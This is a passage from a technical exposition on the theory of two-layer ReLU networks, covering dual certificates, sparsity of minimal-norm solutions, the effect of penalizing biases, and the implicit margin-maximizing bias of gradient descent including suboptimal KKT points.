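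η(w) = z·w, where z is the sum of pᵢxᵢ over the points that are on.

On the unit sphere, z·w has one local maximum, at z/‖z‖, and one local minimum, at −z/‖z‖. Since η never exceeds 1, any direction inside the region where η equals 1 is a local maximum and must be z/‖z‖. Likewise, η can equal −1 only at −z/‖z‖. These two directions can't both lie in the region, because reversing a direction turns its "on" points off. So η reaches ±1 at most once inside each region. The same argument covers neurons that bend exactly at some data points, with w restricted to vectors perpendicular to those points and z projected onto the subspace of such vectors.

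This also gives a formula for the neurons. An atom inside a region points along a weighted sum of the data points that turn it on, or exactly opposite to that sum if its output weight is negative. If the training objective is ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² plus λ times the norm, the weights are the scaled errors,

pᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/λ.

We can therefore compute η from a trained network's errors. If η stays within ±1 and reaches ±1 at the network's neurons, training has found a global minimum.

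Del Grande and colleagues ran this check on a bias-free network of 100,000 neurons trained on five points in the plane. They deleted neurons with output weights below 0.01 every 200 steps, which left three atoms of sizes 1.31, 1.26 and −2.58. The certificate reached 1 at the two positive atoms and −1 at the negative one, and stayed between those values elsewhere. These certificate values are better evidence of a sparse minimum than the number of atoms, since the deletions reduce that number.

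The three neurons don't fit the data closely. Calculated from the published weights, the network's output at the first point is about 0.19, while the target is 0.8. As the researchers lowered λ from 1 to 5×10⁻⁷, which forces a closer fit, the number of neurons rose but stayed below the theoretical limit of 10. Part of the sparsity at the larger penalty therefore came from leaving some of the data unfitted.

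### Counting activation patterns

How many atoms the stronger theorem allows depends on the number of possible patterns. For n points in general position with d inputs and a bias, a classical count by Cover gives

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For ten points in the plane, this is 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92. In geometric terms, there are 46 ways for a line to divide the ten points into two groups, if we include leaving them all on one side, and a neuron can be on for either group.

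For ten points, some minimal-norm network has at most 10 atoms, while the number of on-off patterns is 92. The refined formula of Del Grande and colleagues also includes neurons that bend exactly at a data point, which raises the limit to 180. Both 92 and 180 are far below 3¹⁰ = 59,049, the number of ways to label ten points as on, off or at the bend if geometry imposed no restrictions.

The gap between n and the number of patterns widens quickly. A hundred points in the plane allow 9,902 patterns. A thousand points with ten inputs allow about 5 × 10²³, which is too many to limit the size of any network that someone could train. A solution with finitely many atoms could therefore still have too many for anyone to read through.

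### When the solution is unique and stable

If the minimal-norm solution is unique, the two theorems combine. The only minimizer must be the one that the representer theorem guarantees, so it has at most n atoms. Del Grande and colleagues give two conditions that together ensure uniqueness:

- The certificate η reaches ±1 only at the network's own atoms.
- The atoms' output vectors k(uⱼ) are linearly independent.

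The first condition prevents any other minimizer from using a new direction, and the second prevents it from distributing the weight differently over the same directions.

The example with x = ±√3 fails. Its certificate reaches 1 at three directions, and three output vectors in two dimensions can't be independent. But the tie depends on the exact spacing. With the points at ±1, the constant neuron is the only minimizer, at a cost of 2. With the points at ±2, the only minimizer is a pair of neurons facing outward, along (2, 1) and (−2, 1), each of size 2/√5 ≈ 0.89. (A free linear part would remove the tie altogether, since the constant would then cost nothing.)

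Checking the first condition takes finitely many steps because each region has only one candidate direction. The second condition holds if, for each of the N atoms, some data point activates that atom and none of the others. The authors expect that their conditions for independence are stricter than necessary.

They also show that the number of atoms can stay the same under small changes, such as noise in the labels. Suppose the noise-free problem has a unique solution with N atoms that meets both conditions. If λ is small and the label noise is at most a small multiple of λ, every solution of the penalized problem also has exactly N atoms. Each one approaches an original atom in direction and size as λ and the noise go to zero. For neurons that bend exactly at a data point, the result also requires the regions that meet there to have different candidate directions.

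If no atom bends at a data point, Del Grande and colleagues can also bound the errors in direction and size by a constant times λ. The bound requires a further independence condition on both the neurons' outputs and their derivatives. This condition can hold only if there are at least as many data points as the N-atom network has free parameters. In the plane, each neuron has three free parameters, two for its direction and one for its size, so with ten data points the result covers at most three neurons. Atoms that bend at data points also aren't rare, since two of the three atoms in the five-point experiment did so.

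To test the rate, they trained on a different set of five points, for which the solution had two atoms inside their regions. They kept λ fixed and added label noise of size 0.0005 to 0.0024. The errors in direction and size grew in proportion to the noise. This matches the local behaviour their theory predicts, but doesn't show what happens when noise is large enough to create or remove an atom.

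### What the finiteness theorem assumes

The proofs that every minimizer is finite rely on three assumptions, and each can fail in practice.

The bound on the number of neurons requires finite data. Each additional point can split existing regions, so the bound grows with the data set, and no finite bound remains in the limit. Targets with a continuous symmetry are a natural place to look for solutions whose neurons spread out. The bound also disappears when a network has to match a function on a whole region. Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh (2021), in *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks*, show that different measures can represent the same function on a ball, even after factoring out a linear part and the choice of which way each neuron faces. Over the whole input space, the measure is unique once these are factored out.

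The merging step and the one-peak argument both require a piecewise linear activation function. Two smooth neurons with different directions generally don't add up to a single neuron on the data, however similar their directions are. With a smooth activation, η would also be curved between data points. The representer theorem still holds, because it requires only that a neuron's outputs vary continuously with its direction.

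The biases must be penalized. Take two neurons on the line, σ(x − 1) and σ(x − 2), with no data between 1 and 2. They merge into σ(2x − 3), which bends at 1.5. If the biases count, the pair has total norm √2 + √5 ≈ 3.650 and the merged neuron has norm √13 ≈ 3.606. If they don't count, both versions have total norm 2, so merging doesn't reduce the norm and both can be minimal. de Dios and Bruna note that their theorems are then false. Networks with unpenalized biases can still have sparse minimal-norm solutions, but they can also have others with arbitrarily many neurons.

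Both theorems also cover only global minimizers, so a network that stops training elsewhere may have any number of directions.

### Least norm is not fewest neurons

Even a unique minimal-norm solution can use more neurons than it needs to fit the data. With data points at x = ±2 and targets of 2, the minimal-norm network has two neurons and a norm of about 1.79. A single constant neuron also fits the data, but its norm is 2.

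Raising each neuron's size to a power p below 1 before summing changes this. At p = ½, the penalty is 2 × √0.894 ≈ 1.89 for the pair and √2 ≈ 1.41 for the constant neuron. The constant neuron has the smaller penalty for every p below about 0.86. As p approaches zero, every neuron with nonzero size contributes about 1, so the penalty approaches the number of such neurons.

Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, turn this idea into a theorem for networks with one input. Their penalty is the sum of |aⱼwⱼ|^p, where wⱼ is neuron j's slope, and it leaves out the biases and a linear part. For every p between 0 and 1, each solution has at most n − 2 neurons and also minimizes the ordinary norm, p = 1. When p is below a threshold p* that depends on the data, each solution also has the fewest neurons of any fit. For all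 but finitely many p, the solution is unique, up to special symmetries in the data.

In Nakhleh and Nowak's theorem for several inputs, the penalty applies to each entry of the vector aⱼwⱼ separately, and minimizing it for small enough p also minimizes the number of nonzero entries. The resulting network has at most n active neurons, but not necessarily the fewest possible, because a network can have fewer nonzero entries by using more neurons with fewer inputs each. Unlike in the one-input case, they don't show that these solutions also have the least norm for p = 1.

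The proof for several inputs starts, like the merging argument, by grouping neurons by activation pattern. Each pattern then needs at most one neuron with a positive output weight and one with a negative output weight. The task becomes minimizing a function over a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. For p below 1, the function is strictly concave, meaning it curves downward, so its minimum must be at a corner. As p shrinks toward 0, the function's value at each corner approaches the number of nonzero weights there. Because there are finitely many corners, some p is small enough that the minimum is at one of the sparsest corners.

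The theorem doesn't provide a practical value of p. Its proof shows how to estimate p* by listing the corners, but there can be exponentially many, and the authors leave open whether a faster method exists. Choosing a very small p to be safe makes the penalty nonconvex, even for a measure over directions. Training can then get stuck, and the dual certificate no longer proves that a solution is optimal.

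In small experiments, Nakhleh and Nowak compared p-penalties with p = 0.4, 0.7 and 1 against ordinary weight decay and no penalty. Networks trained with the p-penalties became much sparser, and much earlier in training, than the others, and p = 0.4 gave the sparsest networks. On a one-input data set, training with p = 0.4 produced a fit with the fewest possible neurons. Weight decay has the same minimizers as the p = 1 penalty when there is one input, but the experiments used a different algorithm for the p-penalties, one that can set weights exactly to zero. The number of neurons that remain after a given amount of training thus depends on the optimizer as well as the norm.

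In special cases, minimizing the ordinary norm (p = 1) is enough to get the fewest neurons. Nakhleh and Nowak cite a result by Ergen and Pilanci that this holds if there are more input dimensions than data points and the data satisfy further conditions, such as being whitened (transformed so that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance). One-dimensional data cannot meet the first requirement once there are two or more points.

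## Exact solutions on the line: how few neurons, and when solutions tie

For networks with one input, theorists have worked out the minimal-norm solutions exactly, so we can count their neurons instead of bounding the count.

Most of this work adds an unpenalized affine term ax + b to the sum of neurons. As before, if the penalty leaves out the neurons' biases, the norm is then the total curvature ∫|f″|. If the penalty includes them, a bend at p adds √(1 + p²) times its change of slope to the norm.

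### Four points and a three-way tie

Suppose the points x = −2, −1, 1, 2 have labels +1, −1, −1, +1, and we want the function f of least norm that satisfies yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 at every point. The function must fall by at least 2 between −2 and −1, so its slope is −2 or lower somewhere in that interval. It must rise by at least 2 between 1 and 2, so its slope is 2 or higher somewhere in that interval. The slope therefore increases by at least 4 from the first interval to the second, so any classifier with margin 1 has a total curvature of at least 4.

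At least three functions reach this minimum. All of them equal 2|x| − 3 outside the interval from −1 to 1, and they differ inside it:

| Shape between −1 and 1 | Where it bends | Value at 0 | Norm, biases free | Norm, biases penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V shape | once, at 0 | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| Flat at −1 | twice, at −1 and 1 | −1 | 4 | 5.66 |
| Parabola x² − 2 | everywhere in between | −2 | 4 | 4.59 |

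The parabola has slope −2 at x = −1 and slope 2 at x = 1, so it joins the straight pieces without a corner. Its second derivative is 2 over an interval of length 2, so its integral is again 4. Computing the parabola exactly would take infinitely many neurons, each contributing an infinitesimal bend.

These three are only examples. A classifier has total curvature 4 exactly when it passes through the four values +1, −1, −1, +1, has slope −2 to the left of −1 and slope 2 to the right of 1, and has a slope that never decreases. For every whole number k ≥ 1 there is a minimal-norm classifier with exactly k bends, so in this problem a small norm does not indicate how many neurons a classifier has.

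### Penalizing the biases breaks the tie

Including the biases changes the norms to those in the last column. The V has its whole slope change of 4 at x = 0, where the factor √(1 + x²) is 1, so its norm stays at 4. Each of the flat-bottomed function's two bends contributes 2√2, for a total of about 5.66. The parabola's norm is the integral of 2√(1 + x²) from −1 to 1, which is about 4.59. Since the factor is never below 1, no classifier can have a norm below 4, and reaching 4 requires all the bending to happen at 0, so the V is now the only minimizer.

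One might suspect that the V wins only because its bend happens to sit at the origin, where bending is cheapest. But it also wins if all four points move sideways. The tied solutions share a total curvature of 4, and because they take the same value at both ends of the middle interval, they also share the average position of their bending. The factor √(1 + x²) is strictly convex, so spreading the bending around a given average position always costs more than concentrating it there. (This is the merging argument for neurons with the same activation pattern, in another form.)

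The size of the V's advantage depends on where the points lie. With the points shifted by 10, the total penalty is 40.1995 for the V and 40.2015 for the flat-bottomed function, a difference of about 0.005%. Dividing the original inputs by 100 shrinks the relative difference by about as much. The minimizer is still unique by the theorem in both cases, but a preference this weak may well have no visible effect on a training run. Whether the bias penalty is useful can therefore depend on how the data were centred and scaled.

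The free affine term matters here too. Without it, the V needs a constant neuron of size 3 to shift it down, which raises its norm to 7. A function that bends at ±1/√3 ≈ ±0.58 and is flat in between has norm 3 + 2√3 ≈ 6.46. A dual certificate with weights (1 + √3)/2 on the outer points and −(2 + √3)/2 on the inner ones shows that this norm is minimal. So this minimizer has two bends, although one would be enough. Both networks still use three neuron directions, because the V needs two neurons facing opposite ways at its corner as well as the constant neuron.

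### Any number of label switches

When the labels change at least three times, the minimal-norm classifiers with finitely many bends are the same functions with or without the free affine term. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) proves this and describes all of these classifiers.

Sort the inputs from left to right, and call it a switch when two neighbours have different labels. With r switches, the data fall into r + 1 segments of equal labels. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the minimizers are exactly the piecewise linear functions that meet two conditions:

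- At each switch, the function passes through both neighbouring points at exactly +1 and −1.
- It bends only within inner segments (those other than the first and last), upward if the segment's label is −1 and downward if it is +1.

The slopes explain why all of these tie. Across a switch whose two points are a distance d apart, the function changes by 2, so its slope is 2/d or −2/d, with the sign alternating from one switch to the next. In an inner segment between gaps d and d′, the slope has to change by 2/d + 2/d′. As long as the slope changes in one direction only, the total change is the same however many steps it takes. An inner segment with two or more data points allows infinitely many arrangements. If it has only one point, the bend must be at that point, so data whose labels alternate at every step have a unique solution even without a bias penalty.

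If the penalty includes the biases, exactly one of these functions remains. It has r − 1 bends, one in each inner segment, which is the fewest possible for a classifier that gets every label right. This part of the theorem also assumes that the first two segments lie to the left of zero and the last two to the right, which the proof uses to rule out bends beyond the inner segments. Boursier and Flammarion had already shown that, with a free affine term, every minimal-norm classifier on the line has the fewest possible bends. They expected the minimal-norm classifier to be unique but didn't prove it.

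This is far sparser than the representer theorem's bound of one atom per data point. Ten thousand points with five switches need only four bends. Points inside a segment don't affect the solution, since each bend sits where the lines through the two adjacent switches cross. Drabik and colleagues note that this creates a privacy risk, because someone who has only the trained function can recover every training point next to a switch by finding where the function equals ±1.

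The function changes sign halfway across each switch, where it is straight, and bends somewhere inside a segment whose points all have the same label, so the bends don't mark the boundaries between the classes.

### What a weak penalty on the logistic loss adds

In practice, people rarely impose a margin constraint directly. They minimize the average logistic loss plus λ times the penalty. Drabik and colleagues solve this problem as well, provided λ is small enough. Their sufficient bound, for a penalty without biases, is

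λ ≤ d / (24(r − 1) n log n),

where d is the smallest gap at a switch and n the number of data points. For a hundred points, five switches and a smallest gap of 0.1, this allows λ up to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The function's values next to the switches are no longer ±1, but the data and λ still determine them uniquely.

With penalized biases, the minimizer is again unique and has r − 1 bends. If the biases are not penalized, there are still ties, but fewer than before, because all the bends in a segment must now lie between the same two neighbouring inputs. If two bends had a training input between them, one could push the part of the graph between the bends further toward the correct label without raising the norm. This would lower the logistic loss, but it makes no difference to a margin constraint once the point has reached the margin.

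Adding a fifth point to the earlier example, at x = 0 with label −1, shows the difference. The V, the parabola and the flat-bottomed function still have margin 1 and total curvature 4, so the constrained problem remains tied. Their logistic losses at the new point are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31. Only the V meets the new condition, so the loss now selects the sparsest solution even without penalizing the biases.

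That depends on where the new point falls. If it is at x = 0.5, a function with bends at −0.5 and 0.5 has the same loss and norm as the V, so the tie persists. More data in a segment generally leave a smaller interval for extra bends, but more than one bend may still be possible. Most of the tied classifiers can't be limits of solutions to the penalized problem as λ goes to zero. The limit can therefore allow fewer solutions than the minimal-norm problem that is supposed to describe it.

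### Regression is less sparse

In regression, the function has to match each target exactly. The four-point example covers one such problem, because all of its solutions equal ±1 at the data points.

Without a bias penalty, joining neighbouring data points with straight lines always gives a solution. In *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data*, Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020) showed that this solution is unique exactly when the connect-the-dots function never bends in the same direction, upward or downward, at two neighbouring data points.

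Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, described the piecewise linear solutions interval by interval. Between two neighboring points where the data bend in opposite directions, every solution follows the straight line. Over a run of points where the data all bend upward, a solution can be any convex function that passes through the points and joins the straight pieces at either end, and the same is true of concave functions where the data bend downward.

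The sparsest of these solutions can have about half as many bends as the connect-the-dots function. By Boursier and Flammarion's count, a run of c points where that function bends the same way needs only c/2 bends, rounded up. Debarre and colleagues give an algorithm that starts from the connect-the-dots function and merges bends until it reaches a sparsest solution, in a number of steps proportional to the number of data points. A sparsest solution is therefore easy to find, but the norm alone does not make training favor it over the other solutions.

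Boursier and Flammarion prove that the regression solution is unique for every data set when the biases are penalized and the affine term is not. Their proof that this solution is also the sparsest requires that the data contain no run of six or more consecutive points over which the connect-the-dots function keeps bending the same way. This condition may hold for targets from a piecewise linear function but fail for targets from a quadratic.

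The guarantee can fail with only six points on a parabola. Let y = x² at x = ±½, ±3/2 and ±5/2. Two bends, at −1 and 1, are enough to fit these points, with a norm of 8√2 ≈ 11.31. The minimal-norm fit has three bends, at −4/3, 0 and 4/3, and a norm of 11.2. Putting some of the bending at the origin, where it adds least to the norm, slightly more than makes up for the extra bend. The gap in the number of bends can become large on longer convex stretches. For random data with convex stretches of, for example, 35 points, Boursier and Flammarion report that the minimal-norm fit was rarely among the sparsest. It seemed able to have close to 34 bends where 17 would be enough.

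Classification avoids this problem because each inner segment fixes the function's value at no more than two points, the ones next to the switches, and the other points only have to be on the correct side of the margin. Regression fixes the function's value at every data point, so a smoothly curved target needs more bends as the data become denser.

The tied regression solutions can be accurate without being sparse. Suppose the targets come from a function whose slope is at most L in absolute value, sampled at m evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. Hanin proves that every minimal-norm fit is then within 2L/m of the true function, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The bound holds however many bends the fit has. So, at least in one dimension, a minimal-norm network's accuracy is not evidence that it has few neurons.

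### Biases in actual training

Sparsity on the line thus depends heavily on whether the penalty includes the biases, and Drabik and colleagues observe that practitioners usually leave them out of weight decay. Two sets of experiments show the effect of this choice.

Boursier and Flammarion trained networks of 200 neurons on a small regression problem with penalty strength λ = 0.001. When the penalty included the biases, the trained function had two bends, the fewest that could fit the data. When the penalty excluded the biases, the neurons' bends were scattered, and the function was almost smooth where the sparse fit had a corner. The same difference appeared with and without a free affine term.

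Drabik and colleagues ran 6,000 classification experiments, with 4 to 12 class boundaries and networks up to five times as wide as the number of boundaries. Among the runs that separated the classes, those with penalized biases consistently ended at or near r − 1 bends. This was especially true with a free affine term, which also removes places where training can get stuck above the minimum. Runs without the bias penalty typically had more bends. To count bends, they grouped those very close together and ignored groups whose total slope change was below 0.01. All inputs lay between −1 and 1, a range in which the bias penalty differs clearly between bend positions.

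The starting point of training can matter as much as the penalty. Boursier and Flammarion found that with small initial weights, weight decay gave sparse functions whether or not it penalized the biases. They attribute this to gradient descent, which they think keeps the biases small even when the penalty leaves them out. In that case the norm being minimized does not limit the number of bends, so if they are right, the network has few bends because of the path that training takes.

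## What margin maximization guarantees at finite width

Knowing which functions have the least norm doesn't tell us whether training finds them, especially when the loss has no penalty on the weights. Even without a penalty, gradient descent on the logistic loss favours large margins. For linear classifiers it reaches the maximum margin, but for two-layer ReLU networks the general guarantee is only convergence to a KKT point of the margin problem. Such a point always has finitely many neuron directions, but its norm can be far above the minimum.

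### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes a single weighted sum w·x. Suppose that some w classifies every training point correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps gradient descent has reached

w(t) = ŵ log t + r(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢŵ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i, and the remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. The weights grow without limit, while their direction converges to that of ŵ, the direction with the largest margin.

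The reason lies in the loss's exponential tail. Once the margins are large, point i contributes yᵢxᵢ to the negative gradient with a weight of about exp(−yᵢw·xᵢ). As w grows, the points with the smallest margin (the support vectors) outweigh all the others, so w approaches a positive combination of them. This is also the optimality condition for ŵ:

ŵ = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 unless yᵢŵ·xᵢ = 1.

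Take two points with label +1, at (1, 1) and (1, −3). The shortest vector that gives both a margin of 1 is ŵ = (1, 0), with α = ¾ and ¼. For the exponential loss, which adds up exp(−yᵢw·xᵢ) over the data, gradient flow has the exact solution

w(t) = (log t + 0.56, −0.27),

and the loss at time t is 1/t. At t = 1,000 the weights point 2.1° away from ŵ. At t = 10⁶ the angle is 1.1°, and at t = 10¹², when the loss is down to 10⁻¹², it is still 0.56°. Halving the angle takes roughly the square of the time.

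Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, proved that a linear classifier gets moderately close to the maximum-margin direction in far fewer steps than the asymptotic rate suggests. The guarantee holds only down to an error that depends on the data set's margin, so it doesn't imply faster convergence beyond that point.

Appending a 1 to the inputs gives the classifier a bias, and the theorem still holds. But as Soudry and colleagues point out, the limit then minimizes ‖w‖² + b², not ‖w‖² alone as the standard maximum-margin classifier does.

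### From linear classifiers to networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a counterpart for networks. Their theorem for gradient flow has three hypotheses:

- The network is homogeneous, and its output varies regularly enough with the parameters for the chain rule to hold along the training path. ReLU networks meet this requirement.
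- The loss has an exponential tail, like the exponential and logistic losses.
- At some time, the loss summed over the training set drops below 1 for the exponential loss, or below log 2 for the logistic loss. A single misclassified point would contribute at least that much, so by then the network classifies every point correctly.

From then on, the loss goes to zero and the parameters θ grow without limit. Every limit point of θ/‖θ‖ lies along the direction of a KKT point of the problem

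minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

For two-layer ReLU networks, ‖θ‖ grows only like the square root of log t.

The third hypothesis is that training has already fit the data, so the theorem applies only after that point. The theorem also covers ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps, but only if the network's output is a smooth function of its parameters, which rules out ReLUs.

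### Why the normalized margin rises

The normalized margin, the smallest yᵢf(xᵢ) divided by ‖θ‖^L, depends only on the direction of θ. Lyu and Li's proof treats changes in the norm of θ separately from changes in its direction.

Write qᵢ for yᵢf(xᵢ) and ρ for ‖θ‖, and let ℒ = Σ exp(−qᵢ) be the exponential loss. The proof follows a smoothed version of the normalized margin,

γ = log(1/ℒ) / ρ^L,

which differs from the exact one by at most log n / ρ^L. This difference vanishes as ρ grows.

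Homogeneity means that qᵢ(cθ) = c^L qᵢ(θ). Differentiating at c = 1 gives θ·∇qᵢ = L·qᵢ, and so the parameters grow at the rate

½ dρ²/dt = L Σ exp(−qᵢ)qᵢ ≥ L·ℒ·log(1/ℒ).

The inequality holds because no qᵢ is smaller than log(1/ℒ). Meanwhile, gradient flow reduces the loss at the rate ‖dθ/dt‖², which is the squared speed of growth plus the squared speed of turning. Dividing this by the growth rate and rearranging gives

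d(log γ)/d(log ρ) ≥ L·‖dθ̂/d(log ρ)‖², where θ̂ = θ/ρ.

The smoothed margin therefore never falls, and it rises whenever θ turns. (The exact normalized margin can dip briefly.)

Because γ is bounded above, there must be times when the direction of θ barely changes. At those times the negative gradient, Σ exp(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ, is almost parallel to θ, so θ is nearly a positive combination of the ∇qᵢ. As ρ grows, the points with the smallest margin dominate that combination, as they do for linear classifiers. In the limit, these two properties become the KKT conditions.

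This argument doesn't show that the direction converges, because the inequality bounds the integral of the squared turning speed but not the total distance turned. If the speed at s = log ρ were 1/s, the integral of its square would be finite but the distance would be infinite, and θ̂ could circle forever. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function for which θ̂ does circle forever.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from polynomials, exponentials, maxima and similar functions, which include ReLU networks. Functions built this way can't oscillate indefinitely, which let Ji and Telgarsky bound the remaining length of θ̂'s path by a function of how much γ has left to rise. The path therefore has finite length, so the direction converges.

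The experiments are consistent with both theorems. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With a fixed step size, the normalized margin was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs (passes through the data) and still rising. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ in the same number of epochs, with a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Ji and Telgarsky tracked the margin of every CIFAR-10 training image and found that the margins stabilized. Neither experiment shows how close the networks came to the largest possible margin, which is unknown for networks of this size.

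The limit can also be a poor guide to a network trained for a finite time. Vardi cites work on linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, which favour sparse solutions in the limit. If training stops at a fixed loss, even one as small as 10⁻¹⁰, large enough starting weights still produce the non-sparse solution typical of the kernel regime.

### One direction per activation pattern

For a two-layer ReLU network, the KKT conditions require multipliers αᵢ ≥ 0, one for each training point, such that every neuron satisfies

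wⱼ = aⱼ Σ αᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ and aⱼ = Σ αᵢyᵢσ(wⱼ·xᵢ),

with αᵢ = 0 whenever yᵢf(xᵢ) is greater than 1. Here sᵢⱼ is the slope of the ReLU: 1 if neuron j is on at xᵢ, 0 if it is off, and any number from 0 to 1 if xᵢ lies exactly on its bend.

Taking the inner product of the first equation with wⱼ makes its right-hand side equal to aⱼ times that of the second, because sᵢⱼwⱼ·xᵢ = σ(wⱼ·xᵢ). So ‖wⱼ‖² = aⱼ², or equivalently |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖, for every neuron. Weight decay balances neurons in the same way, but there is no penalty here. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) explain the balance through the training path. Gradient flow keeps ‖wⱼ‖² − aⱼ² constant for each neuron, and this difference becomes negligible as the parameters grow.

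The first equation also determines the neuron's direction. If no training point lies on the bend, it reduces to

wⱼ = aⱼz, where z is the sum of αᵢyᵢxᵢ over the points that turn neuron j on.

All active neurons with the same activation pattern and output sign therefore share one direction, which is z/‖z‖ if aⱼ is positive and −z/‖z‖ if aⱼ is negative. As with minimal-norm networks, only one of these two directions can occur for a given pattern.

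If some training points lie on the bend, the earlier projection removes their unknown slopes sᵢⱼ from the equation and again leaves one direction for each pattern and sign.

Every KKT point therefore has a finite effective width. The stronger finiteness theorem for minimal-norm networks extends to networks that are not minimal, with the same limits of 180 directions for ten points in the plane and thousands for a hundred. The representer theorem's bound of n does not extend to them, because it already fails for some minimal-norm networks.

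Counting equations suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the number of directions is usually much smaller than these limits. Since |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖, the vector z must have length exactly 1 for every pattern in use. Each pattern therefore adds an equation that the multipliers must satisfy. At most n multipliers are nonzero, so having more than n directions would normally require a coincidence, such as a symmetry in the data.

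### A certificate only for the directions in use

The multipliers also define a candidate for the dual certificate, the function that proves optimality if it stays between −1 and 1:

η(u) = Σ αᵢyᵢσ(u·xᵢ), for unit vectors u.

Dividing the second KKT condition by ‖wⱼ‖ shows that η equals the sign of aⱼ, which is ±1, at the direction of every active neuron. The first condition makes η stationary there, so turning the neuron slightly doesn't change η to first order. If a training point lies on the neuron's bend, η can instead have a corner. For the network to have the least norm among networks of any width, some valid choice of multipliers must also keep η between −1 and 1 at every other direction.

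The KKT conditions therefore amount to optimality among networks that use only the existing neuron directions. At a KKT point the multipliers add up to the network's norm, Σ|aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, so by the same argument as for a full certificate, no network restricted to those directions can keep every margin at 1 or more with a smaller norm. A KKT point can thus be suboptimal only because a better direction is missing.

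### Networks that miss a better direction

Vardi and colleagues show how this can happen with two neurons and no biases. The training points are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. At the start, one neuron is on at both points and has a positive output weight, while the other is off at both. The second neuron has zero gradient, so it never moves. As the first grows, the second becomes negligible, and the network converges to a single active neuron along (0, 1).

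At the KKT point, this neuron has w = (0, 2) and a = 2. It outputs 1 at both points, and its norm is 4. Using a separate neuron for each point, along (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), would also give both points a margin of 1, with a total norm of 1.94. The multipliers at the KKT point are both 2, so η is 1 along (0, 1) but about 2.06 along (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), where the network has no neurons.

This KKT point isn't a local optimum. Turning the first neuron slightly and giving the second a small nonzero size can reduce the norm while keeping both margins at 1. Gradient flow doesn't find this improvement because the second neuron is off at both data points.

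With uniformly random directions and output signs, a two-neuron network starts this way about 0.6% of the time. A wide network will probably start with at least one neuron that responds to just one of the points. But when the failure occurs, it can be arbitrarily bad. If the second coordinate is 0.01 instead of ¼, the KKT point has a norm of 100, while the optimum's norm stays at about 2.

The suboptimal network also has fewer directions than the optimal one (one instead of two), so a small effective width is not evidence that training has minimized the norm.

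Such failures can occur even without dead neurons. Vardi and colleagues construct a four-neuron example in which every neuron keeps nonzero weights, but gradient flow still converges to a KKT point that isn't a local optimum. They prove that the KKT point is locally optimal if no training point lies on any neuron's bend. Small changes to the network then leave every activation pattern unchanged, so the outputs on the data are linear in the products aⱼwⱼ. Since the norm is the sum of the lengths of these products, the problem is locally convex. Even then, the point may not be a global optimum, because a better solution could require different activation patterns.

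### Too many bends on the line

When the input is one-dimensional, a suboptimal KKT point can also have more bends than the optimal function. Drabik and colleagues consider the points x = −2, −1, 1, 2 with labels +1, −1, +1, −1, and leave the biases out of the norm. The minimum-norm function joins the points with straight lines of slope −2, 1 and −2. Its slope changes by 3 at two places, so its norm is 6. They also found KKT points with norms of 7 and 11, which pass through the same four points but have extra bends outside the data.

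One version of the network with norm 11 bends at −3, −1, 1 and 3. The two outer bends contribute 2.5 each to the norm and do nothing for the fit between −2 and 2 that the other neurons couldn't do more cheaply. Its multipliers are 2, 3.5, 3.5 and 2, which again add up to the norm. They give the following values of η for neurons with a slope of size 1:

| Position of bend | η, neuron facing right | η, neuron facing left |
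|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 (in use) | 0 |
| −1 | 1 (in use) | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 (in use) |
| 3 | 0 | 1 (in use) |

The four active neurons all have η = ±1, as the KKT conditions require. But reversing either of the two inner neurons would give a direction where η is 2 or −2. For each unit of weight added in that direction, we could remove two units from the existing neurons.

A four-neuron network has no unused neurons, and Drabik and colleagues report that the KKT point is a local minimum. With a fifth neuron of size zero, it would still be a KKT point but not a local minimum, because that neuron could grow in one of the better directions. So extra width doesn't remove the suboptimal KKT point, but it can let the network move from there to a better solution.

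The problem persists when the norm includes the biases, as it does in Lyu and Li's theorem. In an eight-point example, Drabik and colleagues found a KKT point with six bends, whereas the unique minimal-norm function has five. The extra bend comes from splitting one at the origin into two at ±½. This raises the norm only slightly, from about 75.2 to 75.7, but this point too is a local minimum. The theorem that the minimal-norm classifier has the fewest possible bends therefore doesn't extend to KKT points. It remains an open question which of these points gradient flow reaches from typical starting weights.

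### What a free linear term changes

On the line, adding a skip connection, the free term a₀x + b₀, removes all suboptimal KKT points. Drabik and colleagues prove that every KKT point then has the least norm among networks of any width, whether or not the norm includes the biases. (They assume at least three label switches and, if the biases count, the same condition on the position of the origin as for their uniqueness theorem.)

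The table shows part of the reason. Since a₀ and b₀ are free, the KKT conditions now also require

Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

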